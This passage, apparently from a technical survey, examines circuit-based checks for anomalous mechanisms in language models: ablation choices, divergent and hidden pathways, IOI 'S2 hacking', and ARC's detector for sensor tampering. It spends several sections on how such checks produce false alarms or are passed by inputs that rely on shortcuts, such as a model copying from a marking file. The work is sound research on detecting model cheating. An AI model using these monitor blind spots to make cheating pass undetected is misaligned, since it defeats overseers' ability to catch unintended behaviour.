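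The reasoning rests on their distinction between deletion and spoofing. Suppose a classifier relies entirely on component A to tell two equally common inputs apart. If A's information is deleted, the sensible output is a probability of 0.5 for each label, which gives a loss of 0.69. If A instead carries its activation from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite. Both replacements remove the correct information, so the extra loss in the second case comes entirely from spoofing.

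More generally, if a replacement is chosen independently of the current input, its average loss is an average over the losses of particular constants. That average can't be lower than the loss of the best constant, so no such replacement can do better on the reference inputs than a*. Any loss beyond that of a* must come from spoofing. By this measure, for the median component on the IOI task, only 11% of the gap under zero ablation and 33% of the gap under mean ablation come from missing information.

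Li and Janson's circuit results also come closest to testing an unfamiliar template. In the Greater-Than task, every prompt follows one pattern, such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18". IOI prompts follow several patterns, so a prompt and its reference may have different words at nearly every position. For the circuits their search found under each replacement, the KL loss on Greater-Than was 0.033 with means and 0.056 with resampled activations. On IOI it was 0.264 with means and 1.779 with resampled activations. The tasks differ in other ways, but Li and Janson attribute the high resampling loss on IOI to the mismatched words. A mean over several templates contains less that is specific to any one of them, which probably explains its lower loss. Resampling should work at least as badly for an x* whose template is outside the reference set, and the mean may be no better if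 all the references share one template.

Optimal ablation doesn't solve the problem of an unfamiliar input. Its guarantee concerns the average over the reference inputs, so on a single x* from elsewhere the fitted constant may do more damage than zero. Fitting the constant to x* alone doesn't fix this, because the result could be a = A(x*), the component's original activation, which would give a gap of zero for any input tested this way. Li and Janson also mention that a component that always conveys strong, exact information may have no neutral value, and that the fitted constants may activate a mechanism the model wasn't using for the task.

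### Two comparisons from 2026

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared all three basic replacements while varying the inputs in a controlled way. They tested five open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a token-copying task. Each sequence had five tokens, a target, ten distractors and the same five tokens again, and then the model had to predict the target. The researchers drew the tokens from four bands based on their frequency in the training data, and a fifth condition mixed the bands. An automated search, run three times for each model and condition, produced 75 circuits.

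To test whether a circuit was specialised for its own band, they started with the connections found in all five conditions. They then added the connections found in only one condition and measured how much accuracy rose in that condition and in the others. The table gives both gains on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy.

| Model size | Resampled: own / other | Mean: own / other | Zero: own / other |
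|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.122 / 0.099 | 0.115 / 0.099 | −0.115 / −0.127 |
| 160M | 0.304 / 0.282 | 0.401 / 0.386 | 0.127 / 0.127 |
| 410M | 0.450 / 0.434 | 0.361 / 0.293 | 0.001 / 0.002 |
| 1B | 0.513 / 0.485 | 0.427 / 0.358 | 0.001 / 0.001 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 / 0.733 | 0.141 / 0.093 | 0.004 / 0.003 |

Under resampling, circuits did slightly better in their own condition, by 0.016 to 0.029, and the difference was statistically significant in every model (p at most 0.028). Under mean ablation, the difference was not significant in any model (p from 0.094 to 0.211). Zero ablation left accuracy below 0.4% in the three larger models. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that resampling produces the small advantage, and that it does not show that the model processes rare and common tokens differently.

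The mean-ablation results are weaker evidence for this than they appear from the p-values. In the three larger models, the advantage under means was two to four times as large as under resampling. It was not significant because it varied more, and the shared connections alone started with almost no accuracy. When the researchers added a band of very rare tokens, the advantage under means was positive in all three repetitions for every model, with p = 0.041 in two models, though they treat these tests as exploratory. The zero-ablation results are also inconclusive, because a model that gets nearly everything wrong can't do much better on one band than on another. Only the 160M model gives a fairly clear result under zeros, with equal gains in both columns.

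The results differed more for the complete circuits. In the 1.4B model, these circuits copied 88% of the targets correctly under resampling but only about 15% under mean ablation, likely because of the choice of references. For each test sequence, the resampled activations came from a copy in which only the repeated five tokens had changed, so the replacement changed nothing at the first 16 of 21 positions. The mean was taken over many sequences of random tokens, so it also removed the identity of the tokens at those positions. Because the resampling reference in this study matched the input almost perfectly, the good scores are little evidence that resampling would work with a trusted set that differs from x* throughout.

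*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, from May 2026, found much closer agreement. It extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, set each circuit to zero, and measured how far accuracy fell on the circuit's own task and on the others. It then repeated the experiments using means over altered versions of the target task's prompts. For circuits made of heads and MLP layers, the accuracy drops under the two replacements had a correlation of 0.97 across 180 combinations of model and tasks. For circuits made of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on the method used to find them. The main conclusions held under both replacements. Removing a circuit of whole components lowers accuracy on other tasks about as much as on its own, while neuron circuits are more specific to their task.

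In two Llama models, using means instead of zeros reduced the damage attributable to neuron circuits found by one of the circuit-finding methods, from 0.49 to 0.36 of normal accuracy in one model and from 0.48 to 0.39 in the other. A high correlation means that zero and mean replacement rank the cases similarly, but a case near a pass mark can still pass under one and fail under the other.

The two studies also ablate opposite parts of the network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* removes the circuit, drawn in these experiments from the top 10% of components or neurons, and leaves the rest intact. Bayat Makou and colleagues keep the circuit and replace the rest, which in their largest model is about 97% of the connections. The check on x* also keeps the circuit and replaces the rest. Small differences between zeros, means and samples can accumulate more when so many values are replaced, so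 the high correlations may not carry over. Neither study takes its references from a different kind of input than the one it tests.

### When the replacements agree or disagree

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), zero, mean and resampled replacements gave the same result on prompts modestly unlike the reference prompts. The paper studies prompts whose examples add one to every sum, so that the model learns to answer one too high. The researchers replaced the activations of a set of attention heads with zeros, with means over 100 ordinary addition prompts, or with activations from a matching ordinary prompt. Each time, accuracy at the off-by-one task fell to 0% and accuracy at ordinary addition rose to 100%. The rise to 100% makes the result convincing, because a damaged model would have given various wrong answers.

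Agreement of this sort rules out one odd value as the explanation, such as a zero that later layers had never received. The replacements can still share an error, because zeros, trusted means and activations from trusted inputs all lack the features that set x* apart from the trusted set. They therefore shouldn't count as three independent tests. In the invented network, the three results matched for the honest long answer and for the long answer with a shortcut, and were wrong both times.

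Disagreement between the replacements can help locate the cause of a gap if someone has also run them on trusted inputs. If zeros produce a large gap there and resampling doesn't, the circuit depends on something constant across the trusted set, and that may fully explain the pattern on x*. If the replacements agree on trusted inputs and disagree only on x*, the new input has probably moved some part of the network into a range where its response is nonlinear, as with the threshold unit. A resampled gap that varies greatly across r suggests that particular references are inserting their own content, as the function with the parameter "file" did.

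On a single input, the smallest gap may not be the true one, because the output can survive a replacement by coincidence. Li and Janson's reasoning is that if one replacement that ignores the input preserves the output, the missing information can't have been necessary. That inference is sound over many inputs, but not on one. In the invented network, the ordinary-length shortcut passed under zero ablation only because zero ablation pushed every score to the maximum, and its failure under resampling was the correct result.

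*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) evaluates a circuit together with a stated "patching setting", which specifies what to replace and where the new values come from. The check on x* should also have a stated setting. The replacement should be the one used to find the circuit, or at least one under which the circuit performs well on trusted inputs, and it should be chosen before anyone sees the result. Trying three replacements and reporting the smallest gap makes the test easier to pass than using any one of them alone.

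## When an honest input fails the check

A model can process x* exactly as intended and still show a large gap. Often the replacements cause the gap. They can put information at the wrong place in the text, pair values that never occur together, or activate parts of the network that normally do nothing. At other times the replacements work properly, and the gap appears because the model uses a new but legitimate mechanism.

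### Positions that do not line up

A component outputs a separate activation at every token position, so the check needs a rule for which position in r supplies the activation for each position in x*. The simplest rule pairs positions in order from the start. Let r be "21 + 17 =" and x* be "Please add 37 + 45 =", with one token for each word, number or sign.

| Position | x* | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Please | 21 |
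| 2 | add | + |
| 3 | 37 | 17 |
| 4 | + | = |
| 5 | 45 | none |
| 6 | = | none |

By position 4 of r, the model has processed the whole sum and is about to output "38". The replacement copies activations from that point into the "+" of x*, so later positions can receive the answer to a different sum. Positions 5 and 6 of x* have no counterpart in r and keep their own activations. The run therefore changes activations in the middle of the sum but ablates nothing at the position that produces the answer.

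Counting positions from the end would pair the two equals signs in this example, but it would fail again if x* ended with "Reply with a number." *reward-lens* copies along the shared positions, which suits the data it was built for because it compares two responses to the same prompt, so the early positions hold the same words. Inputs drawn from a trusted set usually don't start with the same words.

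Circuit researchers often avoid the problem by generating every text from one template, or by identifying a few roles that all their templates share. The IOI researchers used five roles, including the first and second mention of the repeated name and the end of the prompt. For less regular texts, *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) proposes a schema, which labels spans of text by role. "War" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another can then both count as the subject, although they differ in length. The paper uses schemas to find circuits, but matching spans by role would help the check too. The check would still need rules for copying two tokens' activations into one and for handling a span such as "Please add" that has no counterpart in r.

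Some tasks have no fixed roles to match. *InversionView* (2024) discusses a model that counts how often a character occurs in a text, where the relevant positions differ between inputs. A researcher can draw either a single circuit in which every position feeds one node that performs a complicated computation, or a separate circuit for each input. Neither gives a list of positions that carries over from the trusted set to x*.

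Even on familiar prompts, the score depends on how token positions are treated. Miller and colleagues tested a version of the IOI circuit that specifies both connections and token positions. They consider this version closest to the original hypothesis, and its median score was well over 100%.

### Values that never occur together

Resampling gives a component a value it really produced, but the rest of the network may never have accompanied that value. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show with a small geometric example how far this can move a network from its normal states. Suppose two numbers describe the state, and the natural states fill a disc of radius R. Measured from the centre, one state lies at (R, 0) and another at (0, R). Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives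 (R, R), whose distance from the centre is

√(R² + R²) = √2 × R, or about 1.41R.

The new state is outside the disc even though both originals were inside it. So a reference of the right kind can still produce an unnatural combination. Grant and colleagues prove that among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only boxes with sides parallel to the axes avoid this problem. If every swap stays inside the shape, swapping one coordinate at a time can produce any combination of allowed values, so the shape must contain every such combination. In a network, this would mean that any value of one component can occur with any value of another.

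The factor √2 applies when both states come from the same disc. If x* is unlike the references, the patched state can be much farther from both groups. Suppose the references fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0), and inputs like x* fill a disc of radius 1 around (10, 10). If the circuit carries the first number and the check replaces the second, the patched state is near (10, 0), about 10 units from both centres. This kind of mismatch, with A = 2 beside K = 1, made the honest long answer fail in the invented grading network.

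A strange combination matters only if later layers respond to it. In another example from Grant and colleagues, a layer computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄,

and the sign of y decides the answer. On every natural input h₁ equals h₂, so the two cancel. Let x* have the state (1, 1, 1, 1), which gives y = 1, and let the reference have (3, 3, −1, −1). Replacing h₂ alone gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1. The answer flips, although h₁ and h₂ together never affect it in a natural run. Grant and colleagues think practical models are unlikely to contain such an exact cancellation, but they say it could arise where a layer's inputs vary in only a few directions.

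Weaker dependence between components is common in trained models. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure it as an interaction. Write Y(u, v) for the output when input u supplies the rest of the network and input v supplies one component's activation. Then

interaction = Y(x*, x*) − Y(r, x*) − Y(x*, r) + Y(r, r).

The interaction is zero if the component and the rest add their effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that its size can't exceed the product of how far the component's output moves between x* and r, how far the parallel routes around it move, and how sharply the later layers curve. If the curvature stays the same, doubling both distances quadruples the maximum possible interaction.

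Their measurements suggest that the distance matters in practice. They ranked GPT-2 small's attention heads by the damage from replacing each one, then by the benefit from restoring it in a run on the reference prompt. Without interactions, the two rankings would agree. The correlation between them was 0.996 on a grammar task where the two prompts differed by one word. It was 0.509 on IOI when the reference prompt had no repeated name, and 0.15 for the same comparison in GPT-2 medium.

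Interactions also affect whole circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing all the heads outside the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact. The same replacement raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been replaced. Whether the outside heads help or hurt therefore depends on the values the circuit carries. A small gap on trusted inputs is a poor guide to the gap on an x* where those values are very different.

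Tests on artificial models can miss this. Of 129 small transformers compiled from known programs, 99 had almost no interaction, because compilation gives each variable its own place in the residual stream.

### Pathways that are silent on natural inputs

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero whenever their input is negative. A unit may be zero on every natural input and become active only when someone edits the network's state. Grant and colleagues call such a unit, or any larger part that behaves this way, a hidden pathway. Their example takes a state of four numbers and feeds it to three units:

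unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states. To turn B into A, the experimenter adds the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B state.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
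| A1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch changes both answers to A. On B1 it acts entirely through unit 3, which is zero in all four natural states. On B2 it acts through unit 1, which the network also uses for A1.

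Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched state to the nearest mixture of natural A states and checking whether the effect survives. For B1 that mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of A1 and A2. The score there is zero, so they conclude that the effect came from leaving the natural range. But B2 has the same nearest mixture, so its effect disappears too, even though it never used the silent unit. Both effects disappear because the network doesn't classify the average of A1 and A2 as A.

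The check on x* can activate the same unit, even though it overwrites values instead of adding a difference. Suppose x* is A2, the reference is A1, and only h₁ lies outside the circuit. Copying h₁ = 1 into A2 gives (1, 1, 1, 0). The units become 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the score rises from 0.5 to 2. Unit 3 accounts for 1 point of the 1.5-point increase, although x* and the reference are both ordinary members of class A.

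Sometimes the effect stays hidden until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context value v. The class scores are unit 1 + unit 2 + half of unit 3 for A, a constant 0.25 for B, and unit 3 + v − 1 for C, with ties going to A. On the patched B1, A and B both score 0.25 and C scores v − 0.5, so the answer is A when v is below 0.75 and C when v is above it. With unit 3 silent, C would win only if v exceeded 1.25. A researcher who tried this patch only on trusted inputs with low v would see nothing wrong, then get an unexpected answer on an x* with v = 1.

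Liu and Chen looked for hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B without planting any. Among standard interventions that changed the answer, at most 0.8% relied heavily on neurons outside their usual range. This is only partly reassuring, because their prompt pairs differed in a single respect, such as "king" and "queen", and each intervention edited one place in the network, while the check edits almost everything outside the circuit, using values from what may be another kind of text. Their method can also miss hidden pathways. In models with planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of the cases that pushed individual neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that combined ordinary values in an unusual way.

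### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a state divergent if it lies outside the network's natural range, and distinguish harmless from pernicious divergence. Divergence is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later computation. For example, a layer that computes h₁ − h₂ gives the same result if we add 2 to both inputs. If later layers use only the sign of a number, changing it from 5 to 1 has no effect, even if 1 never naturally occurs beside the other values. Divergence can be pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or causes a change that appears only in other contexts.

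The classification depends on the claim under test. Adding 2 to both inputs doesn't affect a claim about the result of h₁ − h₂, but it does affect a claim about how much each input contributes. Liu and Chen add that an unnatural state may be acceptable if someone only wants to show that editing a certain direction can control the model. It is a problem if they want to show how the model normally works.

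Divergence that later layers don't use can't make x* fail the check, because it doesn't change the output. When the output does change, the result may support one conclusion but not another. For example, the honest long answer's failure revealed a flaw in the proposed circuit but no cheating.

To see how common divergence is, Grant and colleagues measured it for three widely used methods:

- mean-difference patching, as in the ReLU example, on 100 contexts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model;
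- sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation from a small number of learned features, on 2,000 activations from the same model;
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which directions in a layer hold a given variable and swaps only those between inputs, on 1,000 activations from a published experiment.

They used the earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance the points in one set must move to form the other. For all three methods, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than two natural sets were from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this divergence doesn't make the methods or their published conclusions wrong. None of the three methods replaces everything outside a circuit, so we can't infer from these measurements how large the divergence is in the check on x*.

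### A legitimate reason that is missing from the trusted set

Suppose the trusted sums are all bare problems like "21 + 17 =", and x* comes with an addition table and an instruction to use it. The model reads "82" from the table, as the user asked. The addition circuit played no part, so the check is in a sense right to fail x*. Inside the network, reading a number from a permitted table may closely resemble copying it from a marking file, and the gap does not measure whether the model had permission.

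The same problem arises in ARC's example of the diamond in the vault, where a detector may flag a clever defence against a robber as well as tampering with the cameras. ARC's proposed detector looks for partial explanations that account for almost all of the behaviour on the trusted set, and it flags a new input if any of them fails to account for the behaviour on that input. If the trusted set contains no robberies, "nobody tried to steal the diamond" accounts for every trusted case but not for the defence or the tampering, so the detector flags both.

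A milder version of this problem can occur without any distribution shift. The detector has to accept explanations that miss a small share of the trusted behaviour, say one part in a billion. If a billion equally common causes produce that behaviour, an explanation may leave out any one of them, and an ordinary input that depends on the missing cause will look suspicious. Christiano considers these false alarms manageable. Circuit searches have a similar tolerance. If only one trusted sum in a thousand needs a component, removing it barely affects the average loss, so the search may drop it. The rare sum that needs it then fails the check.

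For the more serious problem, Christiano proposes two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If nobody comes or the defence works, the diamond is safe, and its safety causes both readings. Tampering also causes both readings, but not by keeping the diamond safe. The detector should therefore look for the earliest cause that the two readings share.

In practice, the detector measures how much of the agreement between the sensors a partial explanation accounts for, and requires the explanation to account for each reading separately on the new input. In the defence case, an explanation can't account for the readings without including the defence's effect on the diamond's safety. Safety already explains why the sensors agree on the trusted set, so the explanation accounts for the agreement too. In the tampering case, an explanation can include the robber's effect on each sensor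 and leave out his effect on their agreement, because that effect never mattered on the trusted set. The agreement then remains unexplained, and the detector flags the input.

Christiano says this looks plausible for simple kinds of explanation, but ARC has mostly set it aside until it knows more about how its explanations will work. The idea is hard to apply to the circuit check because the idea requires including a cause's effect on each sensor separately from its effect on the sensors' agreement, and a circuit can only include or exclude whole components and connections. Christiano also notes that flagging every unfamiliar situation for someone to oversee may be enough for some purposes, such as catching a model that deliberately misbehaves after training.

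### Distance from natural activations

A large distance between patched and natural activations is a warning that the replacements may have caused the failure. That distance needs a baseline, because natural activations also differ from one another. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses two baselines in a study of how the Gemma 3 model states its confidence in an answer. The first is the normal variation between activations at the same position over 3,000 trials, and the second is a control position, the token right after the one of interest. The edits moved activations about equally far at both positions but had markedly different effects on the stated confidence, so general disruption can't easily explain the result. The comparison doesn't rule out a hidden pathway that only the position of interest can activate.

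*reward-lens* turns distance into a rule. It first records a component's activations on a set of clean inputs and computes their mean μ and covariance Σ, a table of how the numbers vary together. For a patched activation a, it then computes the Mahalanobis distance

D = √[ (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ) ].

For a single number, D is how many standard deviations a lies from the mean. For several numbers, it also takes their correlations into account. The rule then has three steps:

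1. Flag the component if D is above 2.
2. Call a flagged component harmless if patching it changes the output by less than a tenth of the original difference in score between the two responses, and pernicious otherwise.
3. Compute a reliability score, 1 minus the share of components that are pernicious, and flag the whole run if it is below 0.7.

For example, if two responses originally differ by 5 points, a flagged component with an effect of 0.3 is harmless and one with an effect of 2 is pernicious. If 20 of 64 components are pernicious, the reliability is 0.69 and the library flags the run.

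The threshold of 2 is reasonable for a single number but too low for many. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, the average D² equals the number of dimensions. About 5% of natural values exceed D = 2 in one dimension, and about 95% do in ten. The library's author tested it on models whose activations have 4,096 numbers, where a typical natural activation would have D near 64. Inverting Σ also requires estimating it from more than 4,096 inputs or adjusting the estimate. A safer threshold is a high percentile of D on natural activations that were not used in the estimate.

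A resampled value is a real activation, so testing components one at a time will rarely flag it, however badly it fits x*, as happened with K = 1 in the grading network. It is more useful to measure distance later, in the residual stream, where the resampled values combine with those computed from x*. The comparison set there should contain benign inputs like x*, since x* may be far from the trusted set even before any replacement.

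The effect-size step doesn't identify spurious failures either. If the replacements are far from normal for x* and the output changes a lot, the rule classifies the case as pernicious, whether the replacements broke an honest computation or removed a shortcut. *reward-lens* itself describes the feature as a partial mitigation.

Liu and Chen tested how well distance identifies interventions that depend on a planted pathway, using cases where the right answer is known. They considered only interventions that changed the model's answer, which the check would record as failures. Mahalanobis distance had an AUC between 0.28 and 0.82, depending on the model, task and type of pathway, where guessing would give 0.5. Distance to the nearest natural activation never had an AUC above 0.62. On the task with "king" and "queen" it was below 0.5 for every model, so the interventions that used a planted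 pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the others. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, normal-looking change can be enough to change the model's answer through a planted pathway, while a change through the model's own mechanism often has to be larger.

Distance can still be informative about a method as a whole. In synthetic tests by Grant and colleagues, differences in divergence explained 73% of the variation in how well 30 trained alignments transferred to unfamiliar data. It is harder to judge a single input, as the check requires.

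A test of what happens after the replacement did better. Liu and Chen limited later neurons to the range they have in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This scored 0.82 to 1.00 when planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, but 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when the pathways only produced unusual combinations. Someone investigating a failure on x* could limit the later neurons in the same way and see whether the gap shrinks. The ranges would again have to come from benign inputs like x*, or the limits might change the answer.

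### Benign inputs and the spread across references

A more direct test is to run the check on benign inputs with the same shift. If x* is a German word problem with a marking file attached, the tester can write twenty German word problems without one. If eighteen of them fail, failure is normal for German problems, and we learn little about x* from its failure. If only one fails, the language probably doesn't explain the gap on x*. The same runs can later help set the pass mark. They can reveal a legitimate new mechanism only if the benign inputs also require it, so if x* has an addition table, the comparison inputs need addition tables too.

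The spread of gaps across references can also suggest that the replacements caused the failure. Suppose most references give a gap near 0.2 and a few give gaps near 5. Then the circuit can evidently produce the answer without the original activations, and something in those few references is interfering. The tester can check whether those references differ from x* in length, which would suggest misaligned positions, or whether the patched model outputs the references' own answers.

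A narrow spread doesn't rule out a spurious failure, because if x* is German and all the references are English, every run introduces the same wrong signal. A wide spread also doesn't prove that x* was honest. If the model copied its answer from a marking file and the replacements remove that answer, the model may have no other basis for its output, which can then vary with the reference.

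## When an anomalous input passes the check

A masked failure is often more dangerous than a large gap, because a large gap prompts someone to investigate and an anomalous input that passes the check does not. The clearest example comes from the IOI task, where the replacements removed a signal that had been working against the model's answer.

### A circuit that does better than its algorithm allows

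Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the IOI task to a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. They describe the circuit as a three-step algorithm. On "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the steps are:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

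Duplicate token heads signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this signal to the end of the prompt and make the name mover heads attend less to John. The name movers copy whichever name they attend to, which is now Mary.

Nainani and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit on two kinds of prompt where this algorithm should fail. DoubleIO prompts mention the indirect object twice, as in "Mary and John went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to", and TripleIO prompts mention it three times. Both names repeat in these prompts, so the second step removes both and the third has no name to output. The table gives the average logit difference between the right and the wrong name, for the full model and for the circuit with everything else mean-ablated.

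| Prompt format | Model | Circuit | Circuit ÷ model | Gap (model − circuit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 | 0.365 |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 | −0.604 |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 | −1.947 |

The model still gives the right name a higher logit on average, but by a much smaller margin. Wang and colleagues had seen the same weakness when they added a second mention of the indirect object. The model's logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the wrong name had the higher logit on 23.4% of prompts. The extra mentions hardly affect the ablated circuit, whose margin is slightly higher on TripleIO prompts than on standard ones.

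The ablation itself explains this. The standard prompts contain no second "Mary", so the circuit has no connections from that position. On a DoubleIO prompt, the two runs differ as follows:

1. In the unmodified model, the heads that detect duplicates respond at the second "John" and also at the second "Mary".
2. The S-inhibition heads pick up both signals. Wang and colleagues observed them attending to the second mention of either name.
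3. The name movers therefore receive a signal against each name, and the margin shrinks.
4. In the ablated run, averages overwrite the paths from the second "Mary", so the signal that Mary is a duplicate disappears.
5. The S-inhibition heads now receive only the signal about John, as on a standard prompt, and the name movers choose Mary with confidence.

Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, after S2, the second mention of the subject. When they restored the paths from the other name tokens, the circuit's margin moved back towards the model's. The new circuits they found on the two new formats contained all the components of the original circuit and added only connections from the extra name tokens.

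The ablated circuit reaches the right answer in a different way from the model. The replacements turned a hard prompt into an easy one, so the circuit's success can't explain how the model solved the original.

### Why the sign of the gap matters

Someone who checked only accuracy would have found that the circuit picks the right name on the new formats, and would have concluded that the three-step algorithm covers them. Requiring a minimum faithfulness score would have led to the same conclusion. According to Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, researchers generally look for the smallest circuit whose faithfulness reaches a target of at least 80%. The original circuit scores 259% on TripleIO prompts, which is far above that minimum.

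The check should therefore also treat a large negative gap as a failure, because a large gap of either sign means something outside the circuit affected the output. KL divergence is positive in both cases, so it doesn't need a second threshold. If a single prompt had the average margins in the table and all the probability were on the two names, the KL divergence would be 0.002 for the standard format, 0.015 for DoubleIO and 0.23 for TripleIO.

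The ratio of 2.586 somewhat exaggerates the problem because its denominator, the model's own margin, is small on TripleIO prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* recommends more leniency towards such samples when comparing faithfulness scores. But the raw gap also grew in size, from 0.365 to 1.947, so the small denominator only partly explains the high ratio.

The tester can find the cause of a negative gap by starting from the ablated run and restoring the original activations one group of positions at a time. On a DoubleIO prompt, restoring the paths from the second "Mary" should lower the margin, while restoring those from "store" should barely change it. The same method works for a positive gap, but restoring the responsible group then raises the margin.

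### Errors that cancel in an average

Signed gaps between the circuit and the model can cancel when averaged. Suppose a test set contains five standard prompts for every three DoubleIO prompts, and each prompt has the average logit differences for its type from the table. The model's mean logit difference is then 2.972 and the circuit's is 2.970. The circuit appears almost perfectly faithful, although it is 0.365 too low on every standard prompt and 0.604 too high on every DoubleIO prompt.

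Causal scrubbing is open to this error because it usually compares the average loss before and after the swaps. In general,

| E[loss] − E[scrubbed loss] | ≤ E[ | loss − scrubbed loss | ],

and the left side can be zero while the right side is large. A model that is often wrong leaves more room for this, because a swap can then correct an answer as well as spoil one. For example, suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the swaps spoil 8 of the right answers and correct 8 of the wrong ones. Accuracy is still 80%, but 16 answers have changed.

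Using averages is reasonable when explaining why a model performs well overall. Random interference between components may change individual outputs without affecting overall performance, so the explanation can leave it out. This reasoning doesn't apply to a check on x*, which concerns one output.

Even on a single input, gaps can cancel across references. If one reference gives a logit-difference gap of 3 and another gives −3, their average is zero, so the tester should average the absolute values and also report the largest one. Two errors can also cancel within one run, as they did for the long answer with a shortcut in the invented grading network. Replacing the outside components in separate groups can reveal these errors. In that network, replacing only the shortcut component would have lowered the score from 0.9 to 0.225.

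### The worst inputs

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso examined the largest KL gaps instead of the average. They tested the IOI circuit, the docstring circuit (which predicts parameter names) and the Greater-Than circuit on a million input-reference pairs each. In one set of tests, any input could be paired with any reference from the same task. In the other, they matched pairs as the original circuit studies had, so for IOI the input and reference shared the same place and object. The table gives the gaps.

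| Circuit | Any reference: mean / 99th percentile / worst | Matched reference: mean / 99th percentile / worst |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 / 9.25 / 14.64 | 0.59 / 2.49 / 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 / 8.03 / 12.07 | 1.38 / 4.57 / 9.97 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 / 4.23 / 5.31 | 0.08 / 0.33 / 0.60 |

For IOI, matching reduced the mean gap by almost 90% but the worst gap by only about 40%. With matched references, the worst gap was 15 times the mean. In one of the worst cases, Jacob gives a necklace and Stephen is the only other person in the sentence. The model predicts "Stephen" and the circuit predicts "Jacob", with high confidence.

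Many of the worst IOI inputs involve a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary contexts but become active when romantic objects appear. If so, the average hides the kind of mechanism that the check is meant to find. But the references probably caused some of these failures. In three of the ten worst matched pairs, the reference begins with the wrong name that the circuit predicted.

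The circuit can give the same answer as the model even when the KL gap is large. In the ten worst Greater-Than pairs without matching, their top predictions were always the same. The gap was large because an input year such as 1694 allows very few endings, while a reference year ending in 01 allows almost all of them.

The paper also calculates how many samples such a test needs. With 59 independently drawn references, the largest gap has a 95% chance of being at or above the true 95th percentile for that input. The sample's 96th percentile gives a tighter bound than its maximum, but requires 1,282 references for the same confidence.

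### References that contain the unintended mechanism

Replacing an activation removes a signal only if the reference lacks that signal. Every IOI prompt repeats one name, so an average over IOI prompts would keep the information that some name is a duplicate, which helps with the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three different names. Resampling has the same weakness. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) notes that if the replacements come from a badly chosen source, the ablated layer can still raise the probability of the original answer.

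In the running example, suppose some of the trusted sums contain a marking file that nobody noticed. One component outside the circuit signals the model to copy from the file, and heads inside the circuit do the copying. When x* also has a marking file, resampling from a contaminated reference replaces one copy signal with another, so the model still outputs "82" and the input passes.

Contamination hides some mechanisms better than others. If the outside component carried the copied answer itself, a reference whose file listed "38" would push the model towards "38" and produce a gap. But a general instruction to copy is the same on every contaminated input, so replacing the component's activation with one from another contaminated input leaves the instruction in place. Something similar happened in the grading network, where the unvetted references replaced one shortcut with another.

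Contaminated data can also put the unintended mechanism into the circuit. Rai and colleagues mixed pairs of tasks in equal parts and searched for one circuit on each mixture. In Llama-3.1-8B, they combined addition with entity binding, where the model has to recall which object is in which box.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
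| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, in equal parts | 0.92 | 0.70 |

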